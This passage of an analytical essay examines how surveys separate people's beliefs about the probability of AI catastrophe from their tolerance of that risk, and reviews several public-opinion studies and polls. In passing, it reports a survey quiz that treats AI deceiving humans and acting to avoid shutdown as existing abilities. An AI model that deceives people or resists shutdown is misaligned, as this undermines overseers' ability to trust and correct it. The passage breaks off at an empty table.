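The study found that individuals differed far more in how they saw risks and benefits than in b. That supports the view that belief explains much of the disagreement about risk, but there are reasons not to apply it directly to AI. Each regression for a single area used only ten activities, so the study could easily have missed real differences in b. A person's b in one area also didn't significantly predict their b in another. If that holds for AI, asking people whether they generally like taking risks, or about their investments, cannot substitute for measuring p*.

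A rating of how risky something seems, like a rating of concern, combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The regression would count part of L as perception of risk, when a joint survey should count it as part of the trade-off. An AI version would therefore need separate questions about probability and severity. It would also need a list of AI policies for people to rate, since a single policy gives only one data point per person. Weber has since replaced the questionnaire, and her page *DOSPERT Scale* lists the 2002 version as no longer recommended.

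### How much of the disagreement is belief

Once a survey has an estimate and a threshold for each person, it can show how much each contributes to differences in their margins for acceptance. The margin is log-odds(p*) minus log-odds(p), so its variance is

variance of thresholds + variance of beliefs − 2 × covariance.

Suppose beliefs have a variance of 4 in log-odds, thresholds have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. If the median estimate is 5%, about two-thirds of people would put the risk between 0.7% and 28%. If the median threshold is 2%, about two-thirds would have thresholds between 0.7% and 5.3%. Margins then have a variance of 5, and beliefs account for 80% of it.

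This percentage concerns why people differ, not why the typical person accepts or refuses the risk. If everyone had a threshold of 0.1%, belief would account for all the variation in their answers, but most people would refuse mainly because the threshold was so low.

Random error distorts the result. If errors in the belief answers have a variance of 2, the variance of stated beliefs rises to 6 and that of margins to 7, so belief appears to explain 6/7, or about 86%. These errors make belief look more important because the researcher calculates the margin from the same answers, so every error in the belief also appears in the margin. When researchers use stated belief to predict a separate measure of tolerance, such errors make belief look less important. Errors in thresholds also make belief look less important. Adding threshold errors with a variance of 2 lowers belief's apparent share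 to 6/9, or 67%.

Asking respondents twice can also correct for this. If the errors in their first and second estimates are independent, the covariance between the two estimates across the sample gives the true variance of beliefs, which is 4 here.

Correlation between belief and threshold is harder to deal with, because no single percentage then describes belief's share. A researcher could ask how much of the spread belief explains on its own, or how much it adds once thresholds have explained all they can. With the same variances of 4 and 1, the answers are:

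| Correlation between belief and threshold | Variance of margins | Explained by belief alone | Added by belief after thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7 | 89% | 43% |
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 100% |

In the top row, people who think AI is dangerous also tend to have low thresholds. Some of their opposition could be due to either the belief or the threshold, and each method assigns this overlap differently. Two researchers could analyze the same data correctly, and one could report that belief explains 89% of the disagreement while the other reports 43%.

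In the bottom row, people who see more danger also tolerate more, which partly cancels out their differences in belief. If everyone had the same threshold, that offset would disappear and the variance of margins would rise from 3 to 4, so people would disagree more despite sharing a threshold. It is therefore better to report the two variances and the correlation than a single share.

For AI, a negative correlation between people's estimates of catastrophe and their thresholds seems plausible. In Weber and colleagues' study, students expected more benefit from activities that they considered less risky, with an average correlation of −0.46. In reality, greater risks more often come with greater benefits, so the correlation probably reflects a general liking or dislike of each activity. If people see AI in the same way, those who give low estimates of catastrophe will also expect large benefits,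 which raises their thresholds. However, Weber and colleagues compared different activities, and the pattern may differ for people's opinions of a single technology. Some people also give large percentages for everything, which would push the correlation upwards.

### When one answer changes the next

People like to seem consistent, and a joint survey gives them a chance to adjust their answers. Suppose Omar wants AI developed and has just said that catastrophe is 10% likely. The survey now asks for the highest risk he would accept. His first thought is 3%, but he notices that this would conflict with his support for development, so he says 12%. He passes the consistency check only because he invented a threshold to fit his earlier answers. A high pass rate may therefore mean that people understand their own reasons or that they made up reasons while answering.

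This kind of adjustment can greatly change the results. In the example where belief explained 80% of the spread, suppose that each extra unit of log-odds in a person's stated belief raises their stated threshold by half a unit. This cancels half of every difference in belief. Belief then contributes 1 to the variance of the margins instead of 4, and the share it explains on its own falls to 50%, although nobody's real views have changed.

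To look for such effects, researchers can ask a random half of the sample for their own estimates first and the other half for their thresholds first. If people who give estimates first have higher thresholds on average, or thresholds more closely related to their estimates, the order matters. The comparison may miss the problem if people adjust their answers equally in both orders. Even when it reveals the problem, it doesn't fix it. Only each person's first answer is sure to be unaffected by the other question, which leaves estimates from one half and thresholds from the other. Because these come from different people, they show no more than two separate polls would about how estimates and thresholds are related.

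Asking the two questions in separate interviews would help more. A respondent who gives an estimate in one interview and a threshold three weeks later may not remember the first number well enough to match it. Méango and colleagues note that researchers often separate survey questions from the decisions they want to study, so that answering does not influence the decision. But some people will not return for the second interview, and others may change their minds in between because of news about AI. Repeating the probability question in the second interview, after the threshold question, would show how far estimates had moved.

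The placement of the policy question also matters. Someone who has just said that AI development should speed up may give a lower probability of catastrophe to justify that answer. Asking about policy last keeps it from affecting the estimates and thresholds, but by then the respondent has spent several minutes thinking about human extinction and may oppose AI more than they normally would. Asking a random part of the sample about policy first would measure this effect.

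### Length and comprehension

A joint survey is demanding for respondents. In Mozambique, Miller and colleagues asked women about ten or so kinds of outcome for every contraceptive method they knew. The women answered by placing from 0 to 20 dried beans on a grid. They first practised with familiar events, such as going to the market in the next two days and in the next two weeks. If a woman gave a higher chance for two days than for two weeks, she had misunderstood, and the interviewer could explain. After the practice questions, interviewers stopped commenting on the answers.

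The same approach could work for AI, but not with 20 beans. Each bean is worth 5%, so Kim could not have reported 4% or 2.5%. A grid of 1,000 squares would allow answers this precise, though it would be harder to use. Practice questions should be about ordinary events such as rain, because an example involving disaster could influence later answers about catastrophe.

The Ivorian students gave unusually clean answers, with no obvious bunching at 50%. Méango and Girsberger attribute this partly to the students' experience with probability, which most people lack. Researchers could exclude anyone who fails the practice questions, but those who remain would probably be better educated than the public and might hold different views about AI. Reporting the results with and without the excluded respondents would show whether excluding them changes the results.

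A shorter survey can ask one threshold question about the benefits the respondent personally expects, instead of stating 20 years and adjusting the answer afterwards. Kim would then give a threshold near 1%, which the researcher could compare directly with her estimate of 4%. This is enough for the consistency check, but it wouldn't show whether her threshold is low because she expects little from AI or because she thinks extinction would be so bad.

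## Whether beliefs cause tolerance or follow from attitudes to AI

Suppose a survey asks about both AI risk and the pace of AI development, and finds that people who think catastrophe unlikely also want faster development. Their low estimates may make them willing to hurry. But some may give low estimates because they like AI in general, and others because they want its promised benefits and would rather not dwell on the danger. All three explanations fit the correlation, but they have different implications for what would happen if new safety tests convinced everyone that the risk was lower. Support for speed should rise if estimates drive tolerance, but could stay the same if a liking for AI drives both answers.

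### How liking a technology changes its judged risk

The students in Weber and colleagues' study expected more benefit from activities that seemed less risky to them, and people judge technologies in the same way. They see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes and food additives as very risky and not very useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this with the *affect heuristic*, where "affect" means a good or bad feeling about something. People judge the risk of nuclear power by their general feeling about it, because that is easier than weighing the evidence. They use the same feeling to judge its benefits, so a technology they like seems both safer and more useful.

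If the feeling is a shortcut, people should use it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across students. The correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. This is modest evidence, because each group had fewer than 30 students and a second comparison, based on each student's own ratings, was only borderline significant.

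Their other experiment changed what people knew. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated all three again. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that they were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, and did not mention benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

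The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only about half the time. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. It did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They confirmed the inverse relationship, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not think it riskier. They also stress that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect, because people might infer one rating from the other.

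Someone who learns that AI is hard to control may reasonably expect both more danger and less benefit, because a system that escapes its operators' control is also a poor tool. Larger expected benefits raise people's threshold for acceptable risk. So whether feeling or reasoning links judgments of danger and benefit, low estimates of catastrophe and high thresholds would go together even if neither caused the other.

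### Wanting the benefits

A *motivated belief* is one a person holds partly because they want it to be true. Finucane and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who wrote in 1980 that people buy the cars they like, choose the jobs they find attractive, and then justify these choices. Someone who wants AI's benefits may play down its risks in the same way.

Suppose Pia's mother has Alzheimer's disease, and Pia hopes that AI will find a cure in time. If she had no stake in AI, she would read the evidence and estimate a 10% probability of catastrophe. The highest probability she says she would accept is 6%, so she would reject AI. But because she wants the cure, she keeps returning to the optimists' arguments, settles on 3% and accepts AI. A survey would record that she accepts AI because she thinks it is fairly safe, even though her hope for a cure led her to that belief. Bad news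 about AI might not change her answer. She could find fault with the news, or she could concede a higher probability and conclude that she tolerates more risk than she had said.

The affect heuristic does not require such a stake, since people can like solar power without gaining anything from it. The experiment in Oregon cannot separate the two explanations, because reading about large benefits makes a technology easier to like and also gives people more reason to want it. A better test would change what people stand to gain without telling them anything new about AI. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of a sample in shares of an AI company and the other half in shares of a food company, then ask everyone how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If the owners of AI shares gave lower probabilities, their stake would be the likely reason, although owning the shares might also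 make them fonder of AI.

Wishful thinking doesn't always go with a high tolerance for risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists people's avoidance of thoughts about death among the reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public. Someone who cannot bear to think about extinction might put its probability at 0% and still accept only a tiny risk of it, because the prospect is so dreadful. Among people like this, low estimates would go with low thresholds for acceptable risk, whereas a general liking for AI would produce low estimates and high thresholds. If a population contained enough of both kinds of people, a survey could find no correlation between estimates and thresholds.

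### Ratings of risk, benefit and value

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population. Each person read 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society, but dropped those answers because they almost duplicated the ratings of personal risk.

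The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and used a regression to predict overall value from risk and benefit. The coefficients were −0.490 for risk and 0.672 for benefit. (The paper's abstract gives −0.504 and 0.710, perhaps from a version without an extra term for risk multiplied by benefit.) Risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation in value between statements. Ratings of a development's likelihood were not significantly related to ratings of its value.

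The 96% is less impressive than it looks because each average combines more than 200 people's ratings, which removes most of the differences between individuals. The figure therefore describes why the public prefers some statements to others, not why one person likes AI more than another. People also rated the risk, benefit and value of a statement one after another, so a single feeling about it could have produced all three ratings. The regression treats risk and benefit as the causes of value, but it would fit just as well if people first decided whether they liked something and then chose risk and benefit ratings to match.

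Some of the averages suggest that this happened.

| Development within ten years | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| AI judges legal cases | −28.7 | 64.6 | −26.0 | −43.3 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| AI makes people lonely | 25.9 | 39.8 | −29.8 | −43.5 |
| AI creates art that sells | 14.8 | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |

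People rated AI judges as a bigger personal risk than the destruction of humanity. Destruction would surely have scored highest if people had rated only how bad each outcome would be, and AI judges would have scored lowest of the five if they had rated only how likely each outcome was. The rating therefore mixes likelihood with severity, in proportions that probably differ between people and statements, so nobody can convert it into a probability of catastrophe.

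The overall ratings are just as odd. Participants had to assume that the development came true, yet they valued the end of humanity about the same as personal loneliness and considered it more useful than AI art. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick impressions, not careful assessments. A study of the affect heuristic needs quick impressions, but they don't show what risk of extinction people would accept.

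The same team put the 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the two groups, this time averaging each person's ratings so that the regressions describe differences between people:

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

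Benefit has about twice as much influence as risk in the public's equation and about three times as much in the experts'. The experts were also less negative about AI overall, with an average value of −4.0 compared with the public's −19.7. Putting each group's average ratings into both equations shows that experts don't view AI more favorably because risk bothers them less.

| | Public's equation | Experts' equation |
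|---|---|---|
| Public's ratings (risk 34.7, benefit −5.2) | −19.8 | −20.1 |
| Experts' ratings (risk 19.3, benefit 15.3) | +0.2 | −4.3 |

Applying the experts' equation to the public's ratings barely changes the public's average value, whereas replacing the public's ratings with the experts' raises it by 20 points, more than enough to close the gap. Experts give risk less weight, but the lower constant in their equation offsets this overall. On these figures, experts are more positive because they see AI as less risky and more useful, not because they trade risk against benefit differently.

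That still doesn't show that beliefs are the cause, because the experts may rate AI as they do out of liking for the field they chose. The results give some sign that a single general impression shapes the experts' answers less than the public's. The correlation between rated risk and rated benefit was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the experts, and the two ratings explained 82% of the variation in value among the public against 55% among the experts. The experts' figures are rough, because there were only 119 experts, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and lists of published authors. Neither survey measured tolerance, since neither included a question about whether people would accept AI development, its pace or any stated risk.

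### Information treatments

An experiment can settle which way the influence runs by changing people's beliefs and watching what happens to their views on policy. In an *information treatment*, researchers show a message to a random part of the sample. Because chance decides who sees it, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the message. The effect of belief on support is then

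(support with message − support without)/(mean belief with message − mean belief without).

In a hypothetical experiment, one message is a sober forecast of low risk from an independent panel, and the other is a vivid story about a family's last days as AI destroys humanity.

| | No message | Sober forecast | Vivid story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean catastrophe probability | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Support for faster development | 30% | 34% | 18% |
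| Change in support per point of belief | | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The forecast lowers the mean estimate by 5 points and raises support by 4, so each extra point in the estimate lowers support by 0.8 points. By the same calculation, Miller and colleagues' message about pregnancy risk in Mozambique raises intended contraceptive use by 0.19 points for each point it adds to perceived risk, among women who had underestimated that risk.

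The calculation is valid only if the message changes support through belief alone, a condition economists call the *exclusion restriction*. In the table, belief appears to matter three times as much when the effect is calculated from the vivid story as when it is calculated from the forecast. But if the true effect is 0.8, only 4 of the 12 lost points of support came from higher estimates, and the other 8 came from something else the story did, such as making extinction seem worse or AI companies more sinister.

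For example, Ravi expects a gain of 20 from AI and considers extinction a loss (L) of 500, so his threshold under the acceptance rule is 3.8%. He puts the risk at 2% and accepts. The story raises his estimate to 3% and also makes extinction feel worse to him, which raises L to 800 and lowers his threshold to 2.4%. He now refuses. He would still have accepted if only his estimate had changed, because 3% is below 3.8%, or if only his threshold had changed, because 2% is below 2.4%. In the calculation, however, his whole change of mind counts as an effect of belief.

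In an experiment described by Newswise, asking people to think of more occurrences of a danger led them to give higher estimates of how many people it kills and to place a higher value on a single life. A story that makes examples of AI disaster easy to imagine could plausibly raise both p and L.

Sober messages are safer, but they can still change more than the belief they target. The low-risk text about nuclear power was very dry, yet it raised students' ratings of the benefits. Suppose a forecast about AI cuts someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 1.5% and, by making AI more likeable, raises their expected gain from 20 to 30. On the log-odds scale, the lower estimate accounts for less than two-thirds of the increase in their margin for acceptance. A researcher who measured only the change in belief, and attributed the whole increase to it, would overstate its effect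 by more than half.

Researchers could partly address this problem by using joint elicitation to check whether people who saw the message also expected larger benefits or gave a different threshold. They could also compare several messages that change estimates by similar amounts but differ in tone. If each gave a ratio near −0.8, the exclusion restriction would be more believable, although all the messages might have the same side effect.

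Even a valid ratio applies only to people whose beliefs the message can change. Someone who has followed the debate for years and settled on a 1% chance of catastrophe may not change their estimate at all, in which case the experiment can't show how their belief affects their support.

### Experiments on beliefs about AI catastrophe

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Of roughly 180 people who chose to attend, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%;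 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

Very little can be concluded from the ratio of 3 points to 6.4, or about half a point of agreement for each point of belief. The increase in agreement was a net change of about two people, in a group where almost everyone already agreed. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. The talk could also have changed other views besides their estimates, including how bad extinction seemed.

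The event did not measure tolerance. The priority question used a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom kept building AI after signing it. People can also reject the statement for reasons unrelated to how much risk they would accept. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of Americans who disagreed with it said other problems, such as climate change, mattered more.

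The clearest result from Harvard is that newcomers to the subject were more likely than experts to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. Ten experts are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the expectation that messages mostly change newcomers' minds.

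*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls that show why a control group is necessary. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked Americans for their p(doom), showed each one of eleven arguments and then asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer again, 20% moved up and 15% moved down. The average rise was about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, presented as describing a threat to humanity, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three weakest at raising estimates, but people rated it among the three most compelling, and overall its results were similar to those of the real arguments.

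Small details changed the results. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. When the counterarguments were removed, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The least effective argument was that experts think extinction is a real possibility. It gave 5% as an example of the experts' figure, while the median respondent had started at 11%. A reader of the post suggested that people moved toward the lower number. If so, a message meant to raise people's estimates could lower them by showing that experts' estimates are lower than their own.

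AI Impacts calls this a small and scrappy poll and did not check the data carefully. The poll directly measured beliefs about the probability of catastrophe but not tolerance of the risk, so we can't use it to estimate how much support changes for a given change in belief.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had a far larger sample, with 10,800 people in three online experiments. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people much more throughout.

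This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't displace other worries, which is the question Hoes and Gilardi set out to answer. It provides little evidence about the link between belief and tolerance, because their main findings are about concern, which mixes likelihood with severity as Brauner's risk ratings do. They report no findings on whether people would accept AI or its pace.

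A pilot study that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closer, because it recorded changes in both concern and support for a policy. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% of people said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. At least 4% must have reported this much of a rise in support without a similar rise in concern. The article may have persuaded them in some other way, or they may have guessed which answers the researcher hoped for. Asking people how much their views have changed also gives weaker evidence than asking for their views before and after.

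Opposition to AI can also grow without a change in p(doom). Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If such a message reduced support for faster AI but did not change estimates of extinction risk, the calculation would divide the change in support by zero.

To measure the effect of belief properly, researchers need either a very large sample or a very persuasive message. Suppose that each one-point rise in people's estimates of the risk really does lower support by 0.8 points, and that a message raises the mean estimate by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as AI Impacts' arguments seem to have done. Support would fall by roughly one point, say from 30% to 29%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about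 33,000 people in each group. They would need fewer than 500 per group if the message raised estimates by ten points, but such a powerful message would probably also change how people feel about AI.

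## What surveys of the public show

In two large surveys, the same respondents said how dangerous they think AI is and what policy they want. Neither survey compares each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe with how much risk they would accept, so neither explains why some people want faster development than others.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a choice experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms), and whether their rules were national or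 international.

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Government authorship and international rules each added about 3 points. The 12.5-point effect understates how often people chose safety over a different purpose, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. The effect implies that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time in the other 57% of pairs, since 0.57 × (2 × 0.61 − 1) ≈ 0.125.

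| Country | Effect of a safety purpose (points) | Approximate share choosing safety when purposes differed | Mean support for regulating AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 70% | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.30 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0 | 53% | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 51% | 5.59 |

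The effects in India and China narrowly missed statistical significance. China had the highest support for regulation, the weakest preference for safety, and the respondents most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Apparently, people can want AI regulated in order to promote it. The Chinese figure for support may be somewhat inflated, since respondents there rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

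Before the experiment, people rated whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society" from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Those who answered 5 to 7 preferred safety much more strongly than those who answered 1 to 3. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them badly.

This fits the idea that people favour innovation because they see little danger, but the question doesn't measure p. Someone who weighs opportunity against risk is roughly applying the acceptance rule, so their answer is closer to a margin for acceptance than to a probability. Someone who answers "more often a risk" and then chooses safety over innovation may only be expressing the same judgement twice.

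Perceived risk is also only weakly correlated with general support for regulation. The correlation is 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for 0.11², or about 1.2%, of the variation in support. Careless answers probably lower the correlation, since only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. But even if half the variation in both answers were random error, the true correlation would be 0.22, and perceived risk would account for about 5% of the variation in support. Similarly, the Rethink Priorities poll found no robust link.

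Support also does not rise steadily with perceived risk. After adjusting for age, education, country and other characteristics, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point support scale than people who saw it as an opportunity. People who chose the midpoint scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw AI as an opportunity, perhaps because people with no opinion chose the middle answer to both questions. A difference of 0.63 points is easy to detect in a sample of 14,239, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Perceived risk may be more strongly linked to preferring safety to innovation.

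The researchers randomly assigned the proposals but not people's views of the danger. Their experiment therefore shows that a safety purpose makes a proposal more attractive, but not whether seeing AI as risky causes people to want safety. Distrust of technology companies could cause both. People who saw more risk trusted these companies less (r = −0.37), a correlation over three times as strong as the one between perceived risk and support for regulation. Lower estimates of danger may explain some of the support for innovation, but greater hopes for AI would produce the same results. The experiment did not address added risk from speed, because no proposal mentioned pace.

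### Harm without safeguards

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults for something closer to a probability. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published them, works to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" and so has an interest in showing public concern.

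Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They also read that critics warn of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, and this warning may have raised their estimates.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely advanced AI was to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies built it without proper safeguards. Two-thirds answered 61 or more, according to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). These answers are far above the median of 15% that Elsey and Moss found for extinction in 2023. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differ greatly. "Significant harm" could mean mass unemployment, and FLI asked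 people to assume that safeguards were missing.

The policy questions allowed for safeguards. 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% said development should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% gave one of these two answers, including 30% who said never. Only 5% wanted either technology developed "as quickly as possible". Someone who thinks harm is 80% likely without safeguards can consistently support development with them. To find out how much difference people think safeguards make, the pollsters would have had to ask how likely harm was with and without them.

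FLI has not published policy answers broken down by stated probability. About 67% expected harm without safeguards and 64% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, so between 31% and 64% of the sample must have given both answers. The 5% who wanted maximum speed could all be among the third who thought harm less likely, in which case lower estimates might explain their view. They could also all be among the two-thirds who expected harm, and might value the benefits highly, expect good safeguards, or think that delay would not help. FLI has both answers for every respondent, so one more table would show which group they come from.

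Bryson Gillette does break down both answers by how many of 16 questions about AI's present abilities people got right.

| Knowledge score | Thought significant harm very likely | Expert-level AI: never, or not until safe | Superhuman AI: never, or not until safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (24% of sample) | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate (61%) | 52% | 58% | 64% |
| Low (15%) | 30% | 45% | 49% |

Expected harm and caution rise together in these results, but the knowledge score partly measures belief in danger, because people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Low scorers may also have paid less attention, and careless answers would make them look both less worried and less enthusiastic about AI. They were less likely than high scorers to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI (48% against 79%), and also less likely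 to call curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI (68% against 91%).

In the whole sample, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may think extinction is far-fetched, and others may accept the risk for the benefits. A few probably misread the scale, on which "good" meant a good reason not to develop it.

### Guardrails, a ban or no regulation

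Most people who want regulation do not want AI stopped. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling and research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Policies offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
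| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban would cover only systems more powerful than today's, and only until research showed that they would be safe. Support for it fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. A pollster who had asked voters to choose only between the ban and no regulation might have concluded that most Americans wanted to stop progress in AI.

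The acceptance rule can explain these choices without any change in people's values, as two more invented people show.

| | Sara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability with no regulation | 8% | 40% |
| Catastrophe probability with guardrails | 2% | 10% |
| Threshold p* | 4% | 20% |
| Ban or no regulation? | ban | ban |
| Guardrails or ban? | guardrails | guardrails |

If guardrails keep most of the benefit, Tom and Sara both prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Tom would tolerate five times as much risk as Sara, but he thinks AI is five times as dangerous. Their answers show only that each expects guardrails to bring the risk from above their threshold to below it. The AIPI results thus fit an explanation based on how much risk a policy adds or removes. They aren't evidence that people accept AI because they estimate the risk to be low or because they have a high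 threshold for it.

The wording probably raised support for guardrails. The guardrails option in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) included a promise to stop AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control, while the no-regulation option listed no benefits of leaving companies free. When a different question gave arguments for and against a formal safety review, 65% supported the review. The institute calls its research independent, but its report's title presents the results as a majority for one side of the debate.

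Another item combined a belief with a policy. 84% agreed with the statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny but sees no harm in Congress looking into it would agree with only the second half.

People can also want rules without being very worried. In the same survey, 78% of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, while 56% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. At least 22% therefore preferred guardrails without being more concerned than excited.

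### When caution has a price

Respondents could support AIPI's guardrails without giving anything up. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about a tradeoff, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead in AI (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey wanted the United States to keep its lead, so many of those who preferred stricter rules were probably choosing to risk something they valued. Change Research sells access to its polling data, which gives it a commercial interest in striking findings, though not an obvious interest in either answer.

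The question states a drawback of caution but no probability of catastrophe. A voter may prefer stricter rules because they think AI is dangerous, because they care little about beating China, or because they doubt that the rules would let China win. Voters who reject stricter rules may, like Fay, think slowing down is more dangerous, in their case because China would take the lead.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey that asked about the moral downside of going without AI. The survey questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and was funded by the university's alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. Some of these sponsors have a general interest in public support for science, but none sells AI or campaigns on its regulation as FLI does.

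| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

Answers to the statement about irresponsibility reflect both how highly people value the benefits and how risky they think AI is, because the statement mentions no risk. The last statement is more informative about trade-offs. If a quarter of Americans really think creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, no benefit would persuade them to accept any risk. But they may not mean it so strictly, because the survey's definition of AI included apps that recommend music and recognise faces in photos.

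Almost half the sample, 48.6%, gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, yet 61.2% supported research involving AI. At least 9.8% must have done both, and these people evidently supported research without believing AI was safe. Some may have valued the benefits enough to accept the risk, and others may have wanted research that would reduce it.

### Sex, party and age

Eom and colleagues report how different groups view the risks and benefits of AI, and how much they support funding AI research. The figures show whether groups that differ in perceived danger also differ in support. However, the risk ratings are not probabilities, and funding research is much less drastic than accepting a chance of extinction.

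| Group | High risk to society | High benefit to society | Supports federal funding | Supports industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
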